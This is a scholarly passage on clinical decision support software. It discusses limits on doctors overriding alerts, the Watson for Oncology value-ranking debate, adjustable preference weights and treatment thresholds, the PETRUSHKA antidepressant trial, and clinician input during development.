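A hospital that wants fewer bad overrides can also make overriding harder. Suppose the bus driver's record now lists his asthma, but a lung specialist has since ruled it out. This time the doctor is right to want to prescribe propranolol, but the software warns against it.

The mildest limit is to require a reason for each override. When an order triggers a warning, the doctor must pick or type an explanation, and the order then goes through at once. Typing "specialist excluded asthma in March" takes a few seconds, and the requirement might stop a colleague who has no such explanation. But if the menu offers "other" or "benefits outweigh risks", any doctor can continue without thinking about the warning.

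The hospital can go further and put the doctor's explanation in the part of the record that other staff read, where they can also see if she left the box empty. She then has to consider her reputation. The next doctor also learns why a man with asthma on his problem list is taking propranolol, which he would not learn if the reason were stored only in a database. The drawback is that a doctor may follow bad advice to avoid explaining herself to colleagues. Patel reports that colleagues already hesitate because they are uncomfortable overriding a system.

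If a rule requires second approval, the order waits until a pharmacist or senior doctor has reviewed the case and decided whether to release it. Someone who did not form the original opinion therefore examines it, which neither kind of written reason guarantees. This takes staff time, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes review by a second physician as resource-intensive. The approver may also never have met the patient, and at night the delay depends on who is available.

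In the strictest design, the software refuses the order and nobody on the ward can release it, so the doctor has to choose another drug or get the underlying data corrected. Correcting the record would be the best outcome for the bus driver under any of these designs, provided that the doctor is allowed to do it and can do it quickly. This block and the second-approval rule are both hard stops, but only the second-approval rule gives the doctor a way to proceed with the order when the record is right and the software is wrong.

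### Trials of a near-hard stop and a written justification

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of a strong limit on overrides, in which 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia were randomised. The test concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect. Taken together, they can cause serious bleeding. When clinicians in one group ordered both drugs, they met a near-hard stop, a block with only a narrow way round it. For the other group, the hospitals kept their usual practice, in which the pharmacy raised the problem.

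An alert counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the near-hard-stop group, 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent) succeeded, compared with 20 of 148 (about 14 percent) in the control group. But the trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

It is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many bleeds the block prevented, if any. Ten minutes is also a short time, since doctors elsewhere have changed an order after an alert and gone back to the original within 48 hours. The four delays, however, happened to actual patients in a trial of about six months. Doctors can often manage this interaction by checking the patient's clotting more frequently and adjusting the warfarin, so many of the blocked orders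 may have been reasonable.

A gentler limit did better. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, worked with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. They studied visits for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds. They randomised the practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions:

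- a prompt that suggested alternatives to antibiotics;
- a prompt that asked the clinician to justify the antibiotic in her own words, and placed her answer in the patient's record;
- a monthly email that compared her prescribing with that of her best-performing peers.

A clinician could still prescribe the antibiotic if she left the justification blank, but the record then showed that she had given none. She could avoid that entry by cancelling the antibiotic.

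| Intervention | Antibiotic rate at the start | Antibiotic rate at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 percent | 13.1 percent |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 percent | 6.1 percent |
| Written justification | 23.2 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9 percent | 3.7 percent |

Prescribing fell steeply even without an intervention, perhaps because clinicians knew someone was watching. Written justification lowered it by a further seven percentage points, and peer comparison by about five. Suggesting alternatives had no statistically significant effect. It may have achieved less because clinicians could dismiss the prompt without anyone knowing.

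The benefit of requiring written justification faded after the prompts stopped. In a follow-up by Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among clinicians who had received the prompts rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent over the next year, while the control group's fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent. The prompts evidently had no lasting effect on the clinicians' views about antibiotics. A hospital that relies on this kind of limit would have to keep the prompts running and accept the extra typing.

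Both trials tested prompts based on simple rules that most doctors would have agreed with if asked. A learned model's advice is harder to rebut in writing, because the doctor often can't see which facts produced it and so doesn't know what her reason for overriding it needs to address. She might write longer justifications, or give up and comply. As of late 2026, no comparable trial seems to have tested a required reason or a hard stop on a learned model's advice. Hospitals that impose these limits on AI advice are therefore extrapolating from trials of rule-based prompts about warfarin and colds.

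### When a hard stop is defensible

A block does good when it stops a wrong order and harm when it stops a right one. Let *q* be the share of blocked orders that were right for the patient, *H* the average harm from letting a wrong order through, and *B* the average harm from blocking a right one. Compared with no safeguard at all, the block is worth having if

(1 − *q*) × *H* > *q* × *B*.

A hard stop is therefore easiest to defend if the error is severe, exceptions are rare, and a clinician with a real exception can get past it quickly. A fast exit lowers *B* because a correct order then waits minutes instead of hours. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of a hard stop, because it includes some errors that a soft stop would also catch with less disruption.

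Methotrexate meets these conditions well. People with rheumatoid arthritis take it by mouth once a week, and patients have died after taking it daily by mistake. Some cancer treatments call for daily doses, but they are uncommon and the prescriber can name them immediately. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, recommends in its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* that ordering systems default to weekly dosing and impose a hard stop on daily oral orders until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. The interaction in the Philadelphia trial meets the conditions less well. The possible harm was severe, but exceptions were fairly common and the process for getting past the stop was evidently too slow for four patients.

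High overall accuracy would not be enough to justify a hard stop on a learned model's advice. Software that is right about 90 patients in 100 could still be wrong in a third of its disagreements with the doctor, and a hard stop would block only the orders in those disagreements. So even someone who accepts that the software is the better judge, and that the doctor should usually defer to it, has reason to reject a blanket block. A hospital could instead collect the disagreements about one particular recommendation and check who was right. If clinicians had nearly always been wrong, and the consequences were grave, a hard stop on that recommendation alone might be reasonable. The hospital would need to repeat the check after each retraining and whenever its patients changed, because the share of disagreements in which the clinician is right can rise even if the block stays the same.

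The process for releasing a blocked order needs to be designed as carefully as the block itself. Someone with access to the record and the authority to release the order has to be on duty to answer requests. The hospital should also decide in advance what happens if nobody responds. If a patient is deteriorating, it could let the order through after a few minutes and review it the next morning. It could safely leave the block in place on an order for daily methotrexate in arthritis, because waiting a day does little harm.

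## The case for adjusting recommendations to the patient

Some people would rather adjust the software's recommendation to the patient than treat it as fixed, as arguments over who should have the last word usually do. A bus driver, for example, may accept an extra migraine each month in exchange for a drug that doesn't make him drowsy at the wheel. His doctor can override software that ranks drugs only by their effect on migraines, but she would have to do so again for the next driver, and a busier colleague might not think to ask about drowsiness without a prompt. If the software asked about drowsiness before ranking the drugs, neither doctor would need to override it for this reason.

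### Watson for Oncology and its ranking

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this case in *Computer knows best?* (2019) against Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. Watson took the patient's age, cancer stage, test results and other illnesses from the record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. Watson then sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up the evidence for each treatment and its side effects, such as vomiting and anaemia.

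McDougall objected that the ranking applied a single value, living as long as possible, to everyone. Of two people with the same terminal cancer, one may want more chemotherapy and the other palliative care. She also objected that Watson did not show that its ranking depended on a value, so a doctor and patient could easily mistake the green list for the medically correct answer. Medicine had spent decades moving away from "doctor knows best" towards shared decision making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes what matters to them. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with a computer in the doctor's place.

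Her description of Watson's value is slightly inaccurate, in a way that helps her argument. Disease-free survival and length of life can differ because a treatment may delay a cancer's return without extending life. Somebody chose between the two measures, and a patient looking at the green list would not have known there was a choice.

McDougall thinks the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. One reply is that the patient can bring them in once she has seen the list, but McDougall thinks this is too late. A patient whose preferred treatment is in amber would then have to argue for it after the computer has already recommended something else.

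She proposes value-flexible design, which bases the ranking on each patient's own goals. She distinguishes this from value-sensitive design, an established method that has mostly dealt with values shared by a whole community. She cites as a precedent a computer simulation for urban planning. Its designers worked amid a bitter local dispute and decided not to favour anyone's values in advance. Each party could say what mattered most to it and compare the plans on that basis.

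### Di Nucci's objections

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), made three objections to McDougall's argument. He first accused McDougall of confusing machine learning with artificial intelligence, a term he reserves for machines that imitate people. He thought Watson was machine learning at most. Most researchers count machine learning as a kind of AI, but the objection fails even on his definitions, because the patient's problem is that someone else decided what the ranking should maximise, whatever the software is called.

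Next, he argued that McDougall had judged a technology by one version of one product. Machine learning can handle a great deal of detail about each patient, he said, so it could take personal wishes into account, and probably better than overworked oncologists do. He is right that developers could build this, but McDougall was asking for something close to it, so his point hardly counts against her. The data behind personalised medicine, such as genes and test results, also do not include the patient's priorities. No blood test shows that a man would rather have a migraine than feel drowsy, so someone has to ask him.

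His last objection was that Watson only gave advice, while the oncologist and the patient still made the decision. In his view, respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in preparing the advice. He added that human doctors have always ranked options before presenting them to patients. He is right that Watson did not take the decision away, since a patient could refuse everything on the green list.

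But ranking treatments, unlike measuring survival, requires a value judgement. Suppose treatment A gives patients two more months of life than treatment B, and B causes 20 fewer days of vomiting. Further research can't establish that A ranks above B until someone decides how much vomiting two more months of life are worth. Di Nucci later moved some way towards this view. In the textbook chapter *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela point out that Watson supported decisions partly by producing its own prioritised list. In theory, hospitals could therefore use it as anything from a minor source of advice to the effective decision-maker.

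IBM promoted Watson partly on how often it agreed with oncologists. Di Nucci and colleagues describe two early studies that measured this agreement. In India, the rate was 96.4 percent for lung cancer, 92.7 percent for rectal cancer and 81 percent for colon cancer. In Thailand it was 83 percent overall, and some of the disagreement arose because local oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. IBM had funded the first study and employed some of the second study's authors. Both studies counted the oncologists' choice as agreement if it appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber groups.

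McDougall's objection would hold even if the oncologists and the software agreed about every patient. Both could put survival first, and so agree even about patients who would have chosen something else.

McDougall replied to Di Nucci the same year in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019). She denied predicting an apocalypse and repeated that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision making.

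### A way to test the dispute

Whether a ranked list makes patients more passive is an empirical question, and Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest how to study it. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which is roughly the ability to decide in the light of one's own values and sound beliefs, and practical autonomy, which is the ability to act on the decision. They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy. A green label, for instance, might distract a patient from what she cares about. They also argue that the way Watson produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy, since if its training left out a treatment, a patient may never get the chance to choose it.

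They propose testing for value-congruence, which researchers already use to evaluate decision aids for patients. It measures how well the treatment patients receive matches what they said was important to them. Researchers could ask patients before the consultation how much they care about living longer and about avoiding side effects, then compare clinics that use the software with clinics that don't. If patients who put comfort first received harsher treatment more often in the clinics with the software, McDougall's fear would have some support. One weakness of the measure is that a patient may change her mind for good reasons during the consultation and would then count as a mismatch.

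None of Di Nucci's objections refutes McDougall's claim that a ranking contains a value judgement. Her claim that fixed rankings revive paternalism is plausible but needs the kind of study that Debrabander and Mertes describe. Her complaint also applies to tools other than Watson. Bak and colleagues (2025) write that most current data-driven decision tools in cancer care still do not account for individual preferences.

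Di Nucci's last worry, which is more useful to designers than his three objections, is that including the patient's wishes in the calculation may make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A doctor who sees a drug ranked fourth would not know whether it works badly or the patient dislikes its side effects. To avoid this, software has to keep the predictions separate from the preferences and show the doctor both.

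### Weights

Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, built a prototype that does this for antidepressants. For each of five drugs, it displays the chance of remission, meaning that the depression largely clears, and the chances of three side effects. The doctor uses sliders to set how much each outcome counts. The software then gives each drug a weighted average:

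*S* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *v* is the drug's value on an outcome and *w* is that outcome's weight. The software ranks the drugs by their score, *S*, and updates the ranking whenever the doctor moves a slider. Stacked bars show how much each outcome contributed to a drug's score, so the doctor can see why the drug ranked where it did.

One of the study's fictional patients, Jack, is an older man with fairly mild depression, diabetes and high blood pressure. He sleeps badly and worries about gaining weight. The prototype shows these probabilities for him:

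| Outcome | Escitalopram | Sertraline | Bupropion | Venlafaxine | Mirtazapine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 81% | 76% | 69% | 79% | 75% |
| Weight gain | 5% | 6% | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Sexual dysfunction | 7% | 20% | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Fatigue | 7% | 10% | 8% | 16% | 22% |

If only remission and weight gain count, the ranking of escitalopram and bupropion depends on how much weight each outcome gets. The probabilities come from Kleinerman and colleagues, but this calculation and the later ones about Jack do not. Higher scores are better, so the calculation uses the chance of avoiding weight gain, which is 95 percent for escitalopram and 99 percent for bupropion. With equal weights, escitalopram scores 88 and bupropion 84. If remission carries only 20 percent of the weight, escitalopram scores 92.2 and bupropion 93.0. They tie when remission carries 25 percent, and bupropion ranks first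 below that.

That tipping point is easier to judge in terms of patients. Among 100 people like Jack, escitalopram would produce 12 more remissions than bupropion and four more cases of weight gain. Bupropion is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks gaining weight is more than three times as bad as staying depressed. Some people may think so, perhaps because they gained 20 kilos on an earlier drug and their diabetes got worse. But a doctor who drags a slider to 20 percent may not realise she is making that claim on Jack's behalf.

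The same slider position also means different things in different programs. Developers often rescale each outcome so that the worst drug on the list gets 0 and the best gets 100. For remission, escitalopram gets 100 and bupropion 0. For avoiding weight gain, bupropion gets 100, escitalopram about 79 and mirtazapine 0. With these scores, escitalopram and bupropion tie when remission carries about 17 percent of the weight.

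So a doctor who sets remission at 20 percent gets bupropion from the first program and escitalopram from the second, with the same predictions and apparently the same preference. The two drugs still tie at the same trade-off in both programs, three cases of continued depression for each case of weight gain. The developer's choice of scale is also a value choice, because it determines which slider position expresses that trade-off. Kleinerman and colleagues call their values "normalized" but do not explain how they normalized them.

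Instead of using the slider, a doctor can ask Jack directly whether he would give up 12 chances in 100 of recovering to avoid four chances in 100 of gaining weight. Jack then knows what he is being asked to give up. Decision analysts have put such questions to patients for decades. The answers are not perfectly stable, since people can respond differently to a 69 percent chance of recovery than to a 31 percent chance of staying ill, though the two describe the same odds.

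A weighted average also assumes that each extra point of risk matters as much as the last and that the outcomes do not affect one another. Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not work like that. Fatigue might not bother Jack until it stops him driving, and then it might matter more to him than everything else.

The case for limiting overrides applies only partly to weights, because Meehl's evidence was about predictions. The slider changes how much the 81 percent prediction counts, but doesn't change the prediction itself. If the software also let doctors edit the prediction, Meehl's evidence would apply in full.

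### Thresholds

Much clinical software recommends for or against a single treatment. It predicts how likely the patient is to need the treatment and recommends it if the probability is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to treat a patient who doesn't need the treatment, compared with not treating one who does.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs the treatment. Let *B* now be the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment brings *B* with probability *p* and *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth giving if

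*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *H*, and so

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The threshold is 10 percent if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 20 percent if it is four times the harm.

Adjusting the treatment threshold to the patient lets software give people with the same predicted risk the advice that suits each of them. Suppose two women have had surgery for the same cancer, and the software estimates that each has a 15 percent risk of recurrence without chemotherapy. The first thinks the benefit of a course she needs would be nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Her threshold for treatment is therefore a 10 percent risk, and the software recommends chemotherapy. The second is a concert pianist, and the drugs can damage the nerves in her fingers. This makes an unnecessary course more harmful to her and a needed one less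 beneficial, so her ratio is only four. Her threshold is 20 percent, and the software recommends against chemotherapy.

Setting one threshold for all patients also implies a ratio of benefit to harm. A hospital that raises its threshold to 20 percent because staff are tired of alerts is acting as if the benefit were four times the harm for every patient, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Whoever set the default before release likewise applied a ratio to every patient whose doctor leaves it unchanged.

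The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the pianist's real risk is 30 percent, a threshold that reflects her wishes will still lead to the wrong advice.

### Exclusions and targets

When outcomes are weighted, a drug's good score on one can offset a bad score on another. An exclusion removes the drug from the list however well it scores on other outcomes. This is the right control for propranolol when a patient has asthma, because no reduction in migraines would compensate for the danger. It also suits cases where a patient flatly refuses a drug.

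PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool from the University of Oxford for choosing antidepressants. Patients using it rank the "deal-breaker" side effects they most want to avoid, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*.

A strict exclusion can rule out a drug that is much more likely to help the patient. If Jack excludes every drug with more than a 4 percent risk of weight gain, only bupropion is left. If he allows 5 percent, he can also consider escitalopram, which has a 12-point better chance of remission. He would probably want to know that before setting his limit, so the software should show what each exclusion removes.

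Excluding one drug can even reorder the others. Suppose the program rescales outcomes from worst to best, and remission counts for 30 percent of the total score. Escitalopram leads bupropion by 85 to 70. The doctor then excludes mirtazapine, which Jack would never have taken. The worst remaining drug for weight gain is venlafaxine at 8 percent, so the program makes that the new bottom of its scale. Escitalopram's score for avoiding weight gain falls from 79 to 43, its total falls to 60, and bupropion moves into first place, although nothing about Jack or the two drugs has changed. A scale that does not depend on which drugs are on the list would avoid this.

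A target is the result that treatment should aim for. Doctors often accept higher blood sugar in a frail 85-year-old than in a healthy 50-year-old, because pushing it down risks a dangerous low. If the software lets the doctor enter the target, it can work out a dose for each patient. Otherwise, she has to override the dose every time. An automated insulin pump may adjust the dose every few minutes, and overriding every adjustment would be impossible, so changing the target is the only practical way for a doctor who disagrees with it to keep using the pump.

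### Several options in place of one answer

Software can also list treatments that are about equally good and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. If all four of Jack's outcomes count equally, with no rescaling, escitalopram scores 90.5, bupropion 89.3 and venlafaxine 86.8. A program that listed every drug within two points of the best would show escitalopram and bupropion. Jack could then choose between them based on factors not included in the scores, such as the price or his brother's experience with one of them.

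According to PETRUSHKA's entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical trials, patients rate common side effects and then see a short list of antidepressants, with the predicted efficacy and side effects of each. They pick one, with the GP's help if they want it.

Lists of options are harder to design when one decision leads to another, as when doctors adjust fluids and drugs for an intensive-care patient over several days. Developers sometimes use reinforcement learning for such problems. The software learns a policy, a rule that usually assigns one action to each state the patient may be in. A set-valued policy instead gives every action whose expected result is within a chosen margin of the best.

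Small losses can accumulate under such a policy. If the margin is 2 percent at each step and only the final outcome counts, a doctor who takes the weakest permitted option ten times in a row could end up with about 82 percent of the best achievable result (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). Developers can guard against this by calculating each action's value as if the doctor will take the weakest permitted option at every later step, which shortens the lists of permitted options.

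The listed options are also equivalent only on the measure that the software maximises. Two treatments with the same survival may differ greatly in how much pain they cause. If the software displays that information too, a patient can compare the options and weigh the difference herself.

### Telling a language model what the patient wants

A doctor using a language model doesn't need sliders to enter a patient's preferences, because she can type that her patient Jack dreads gaining weight. She will find it much harder to tell what difference that sentence made to the recommendation.

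*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how four families of language models responded to statements of patients' values. The models acknowledged the values every time a prompt contained them, and all four families shifted their recommendations. The average shift ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 on the study's measure of how aggressive the recommended treatment was. The models' default leanings also differed between families and between areas of medicine. A hospital that switches from one model to another may therefore unintentionally change how much its patients' wishes affect the recommendations.

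Telling the models to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case made their recommendations less sensitive to those values. Two other methods improved the match between recommendations and values. Both required the model to compare several aspects of the treatments with the patient's values before recommending anything.

The study warns that a model's assurance that it considered the patient's values may hide advice that has barely changed. This is a real danger, but unchanged advice can be correct. Jack's worry about his weight should not change the recommendation of escitalopram unless he minds weight gain more than three times as much as staying depressed. With a weighted score, the doctor can check whether a preference was strong enough to change the recommendation. With a language model, she can run a cruder test by entering the opposite preference or an extreme one. If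 the model still recommends escitalopram for a man who says he would rather stay depressed than gain a single kilo, the sentence about weight probably had no effect.

### What doctors did with adjustable weights

Kleinerman and colleagues tested their prototype on 22 physicians, 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care doctors, mostly in Israel, the United States and Canada. They collected the data between June and August 2022 and published the results in July 2026. Each doctor worked online through three fictional patients, including Jack, and used a different version of the software for each:

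- one showed only the probabilities, so the doctor had to combine them in her head;
- one ranked the drugs with fixed weights, which three senior psychiatrists had agreed for each patient;
- one ranked the drugs with weights that the doctor set herself.

The researchers randomised which version went with which patient. They asked each doctor to choose a drug before seeing any output, and to make a final choice afterwards. The researchers had made up plausible probabilities using the literature and expert opinion, rather than taking them from a working model.

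| Version | Usefulness, out of 5 | Choices revised |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own weights | 4.18 | 33.3% |
| Fixed expert weights | 3.41 | 15.8% |
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 26.3% |

The doctors liked setting the weights. The difference in usefulness ratings was statistically significant, although the researchers used a test designed for separate groups, and here the same doctors rated all three versions. The sliders did not seem to slow the doctors down much. They spent about six minutes on average with the sliders, a little over five with fixed weights and nearly seven with the probabilities alone, and these differences were not statistically significant.

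The evidence on revised choices is much weaker. The software recorded a first choice in only 56 of the 66 trials (84.8 percent). The published percentages fit six revisions out of 18, three out of 19 and five out of 19. If those counts are right, adjustable weights produced one more revision than plain probabilities did. Kleinerman and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison.

More doctors said they had changed their minds than the software's record can account for. After using their own weights, 13 of the 22 doctors (59.1 percent) said they had changed their initial choice. The record allows for only about ten, even if all the doctors with no recorded first choice had changed their minds.

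More importantly, nobody knows whether the revised choices were better, because the fictional patients had no outcomes and the researchers did not define a correct drug for each. A doctor who switched from sertraline to escitalopram may have improved Jack's treatment or may have trusted a made-up percentage too much. The study shows that doctors find such a control useful and will sometimes change a prescription while using it. The researchers call it an exploratory pilot. Their affiliations include Aifred Health, a Montreal company that develops decision support for depression, so some of them may have a commercial interest in the findings.

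The fixed weights had the least effect, and Kleinerman and colleagues suspect that experts dismiss software that dictates how to value outcomes. One psychiatrist said that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". But a primary care doctor preferred the fixed weights because "it felt like magic", and wondered what the AI was for if doctors had to set the weights themselves. Only three participants gave interviews, so these remarks may not be typical. Still, a doctor who rarely treats severe depression might reasonably want to start from a specialist's weights and adjust them.

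### A trial with patients

The evidence from PETRUSHKA is stronger, because it comes from real patients. According to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, the tool combines prediction models with preferences that patients and clinicians enter during the consultation, mainly about common side effects that are not dangerous. Its data came from 130 randomised trials with more than 40,000 participants and the records of over 25 million primary care patients in England.

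In *A decision support system to personalize antidepressant treatment*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 271 patients to the PETRUSHKA tool and 269 to usual care. After eight weeks, 17 percent of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their treatment, compared with 27 percent of the usual-care group (ReachMD, *Evaluating a Decision Support Tool for Antidepressant Selection*, 2026). The PETRUSHKA group also had lower depression and anxiety scores at 24 weeks.

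The University of Oxford's announcement, *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), calls this trial the first to show that a clinical prediction tool for mental health is effective. Oxford developed the tool, and the trial had two serious weaknesses: it was not double-blind, and a large amount of data was missing. Patients who knew they had helped choose their drug may have kept taking it for that reason, although a doctor might welcome that effect.

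The trial also cannot show how much the patients' preferences contributed, because usual care lacked the predictions and the short list as well as the ratings. The tool might have worked nearly as well if it had given everyone with the same clinical details the same list, whatever their preferences. To find out, researchers would have to compare PETRUSHKA with a version that used fixed weights, the comparison Kleinerman and colleagues made with fictional patients.

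### Adjusting until the software agrees

One objection to adjustable weights is that a clinician can use them to get the answer she already wanted. A doctor who has always prescribed bupropion can lower the weight on remission until bupropion ranks first. In one way this is worse than an override, because the recommendation appears to support her choice and no override is recorded. One doctor in the Kleinerman study said that the tool "confirmed the decision I had in mind", but a doctor who had rigged the weights could truthfully say the same.

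The study is weak evidence against the objection. Doctors revised at least as many of their first choices with the sliders as they did when they saw plain probabilities, and they should have revised fewer if they had used the sliders only to justify those choices. But the patients were fictional, so the doctors had little reason to manipulate the sliders. A busy doctor with real patients and a drug she trusts might behave differently.

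The arithmetic sets a firmer limit on rigging the result. Escitalopram has better figures for Jack than sertraline or venlafaxine on all four outcomes, so no combination of weights can put either of those drugs first. A doctor who wants him to take sertraline has to override the software openly. She can rig the result only in favour of bupropion or mirtazapine, each of which is best at avoiding some side effect. Even then, her weights imply a claim that a colleague can challenge, such as that weight gain is more than three times as bad for Jack as continued depression. If she instead overrides the software and gives "clinical judgement" as the reason, the colleague has much less to question.

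Designers can make rigging harder by having the doctor enter the weights before she sees the ranking. If she changes them later, the software can keep the original ranking on the screen next to the new one. It can also show the weight at which the top recommendation changes, for instance that escitalopram ranks first unless remission counts for less than 25 percent. Doctors should be free to change the weights after seeing the result, as long as others can see the change, because a surprising ranking sometimes makes people realise that they misjudged what they wanted.

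It also matters who sets the weights. In the Kleinerman study, the doctor set them alone. Jack had said he was worried about his weight, but she decided how much that worry counted. If she did so without asking him, McDougall's complaint about Watson would apply to her too. One participant objected that expert weights "are no substitute for engaging patients in their own care", and the same is true of a doctor's weights. With PETRUSHKA, patients rate the side effects themselves, so a doctor who wanted a different drug ranked first would have to change her patient's answers, probably with him present.

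## What clinicians can specify during development

Doctors and patients can use only the controls that developers build, so clinicians who want a say in what users can adjust need to take part during development.

Many clinicians join the development of medical AI late. Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI*, cite a systematic review of AI tools whose developers had sought clinicians' input. Clinicians took part throughout development in 22 percent of the studies and at deployment in 82 percent. The share involved throughout development is probably lower across all medical AI, because the review excluded tools whose developers never sought clinicians' input.

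### Decisions to make before release

Clinicians can help to decide:

- which patients the system is for;
- when it should stay silent;
- which settings users can change, and within what limits;
- where each setting stands if nobody changes it;
- which reasons for an override are acceptable;
- who may override;
- what happens after an override.

A system can give bad advice about patients its developers didn't have in mind. INFLUENCE, for example, estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues report in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that researchers used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. The clinicians and AI experts interviewed for the paper wanted specific warnings against misuse. An oncologist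 on the development team might have foreseen this case, and the tool could then have asked whether treatment was complete and given no estimate if it wasn't.

Clinicians also know which patients are missing from the data. Banerji and colleagues compare two people who have lost weight. One has lung cancer and has blood tests, scans, a biopsy and genetic tests. The other has taken up exercise, and a doctor can reassure him after hearing his history. A database of people who had every test will contain too many with serious disease, so a system trained on it may be of little use for the man who exercises. The system could give no advice about him, but the screen should then show "not enough data for advice" instead of staying blank.

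Each setting needs a limited range as well as a label. In *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies and found that clinicians wanted to adjust alert thresholds to suit their patients and the way their ward worked. Staff who are tired of alerts might raise the threshold until almost none appear, so the clinicians advising the developer might let wards choose only a threshold between, say, 10 and 20 percent. The default should suit a patient for whom nobody has entered a preference.

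At UC Davis, a nurse and her hospital described different rules for setting aside a sepsis alert. Before the alert went live, nurses and physicians could have settled whether a nurse may delay the blood draw, on what grounds, and whom she has to tell. Clinicians can also specify what the software does after an override. If a doctor rejects propranolol for the bus driver today, the software could suggest it again at his next visit, ask her whether her reason still applies, or never suggest it to him again. The last option would be right if she rejected the drug because of his asthma, but not if the pharmacy had run out.

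### Matching settings to the clinic

Zając (2024), in *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, offers a framework for working out which settings a system needs. His doctoral thesis draws on AI4XRAY, a project to build a chest X-ray tool for radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. He held 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists at seven sites, using successive versions of a prototype, and identified four things to configure:

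| What to configure | What it means for a chest X-ray system |
|---|---|
| Medical focus | The findings that the system looks for |
| Functionality | What it does with them, such as putting urgent images first or checking a finished report |
| Decision threshold | The probability above which it reports a finding |
| Explanation | How it shows the reasons for its output |

What clinicians specify should fit the type of clinic, the user's expertise, the patient's context (including medical history and whether they are in hospital) and the user's situation (workload and available time). Zając adds medical knowledge, that is, the definitions and procedures that determine what a finding means.

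Checks on finished reports may help radiologists at primary care clinics more than radiologists at specialised hospitals. Junior doctors who can't ask a supervisor about every image may want a second opinion on faint or rare findings. Some radiologists suggested that the system send apparently normal images to junior colleagues, but only during a backlog, because juniors who always got these images wouldn't learn from harder cases.

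Thresholds can also vary by setting. An emergency department might set a low threshold for a collapsed lung, which can kill quickly, and accept more false alarms than an outpatient clinic would. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians wanted explanations to focus on factors they could change. They could not act on an explanation that the patient was old. One anaesthetist wanted to know what blood pressure would reduce the patient's risk.

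Zając distinguishes configuration before use from configuration in use. Before use, developers and clinicians might choose which findings the system detects based on the patients a clinic typically sees. In use, a radiologist might turn on a second-opinion function for one difficult image and leave it off for the rest.

Configuration in use, as he defines it, covers any adjustment made after the system enters clinical practice. It therefore includes both a doctor's change for one patient and a department's change for everybody, which need different safeguards. The doctor can look at her patient and judge whether the new setting suits him. The department should first test a new threshold on past cases, because nobody can make that judgement individually for the thousands of people it will affect.

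Decisions about labelling training data can limit which options are available later. Radiologists labelled X-rays to produce training data for AI4XRAY, and at first they also marked where each finding was. Key participants found this so tedious that the project stopped asking for locations in order to keep these participants. That was probably a sensible trade-off, but it left developers with less data for training a model to show where its findings are, if radiologists later want that kind of explanation.

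Zając's sessions did not use prospective patient data, so they could not show whether a system configured in this way improves care.

### How to find out what to specify

Ideally, a project would start with observing clinicians at work. Zając spent 67 hours observing practice at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya. The work differed more between types of clinic than between the two countries, so separate settings for each country would have missed the larger difference. A single radiologist probably couldn't have told him this, because she mainly knows her own clinic. Observers can also note which existing warnings staff dismiss without reading, but they can't see how staff will treat a system that doesn't exist yet.

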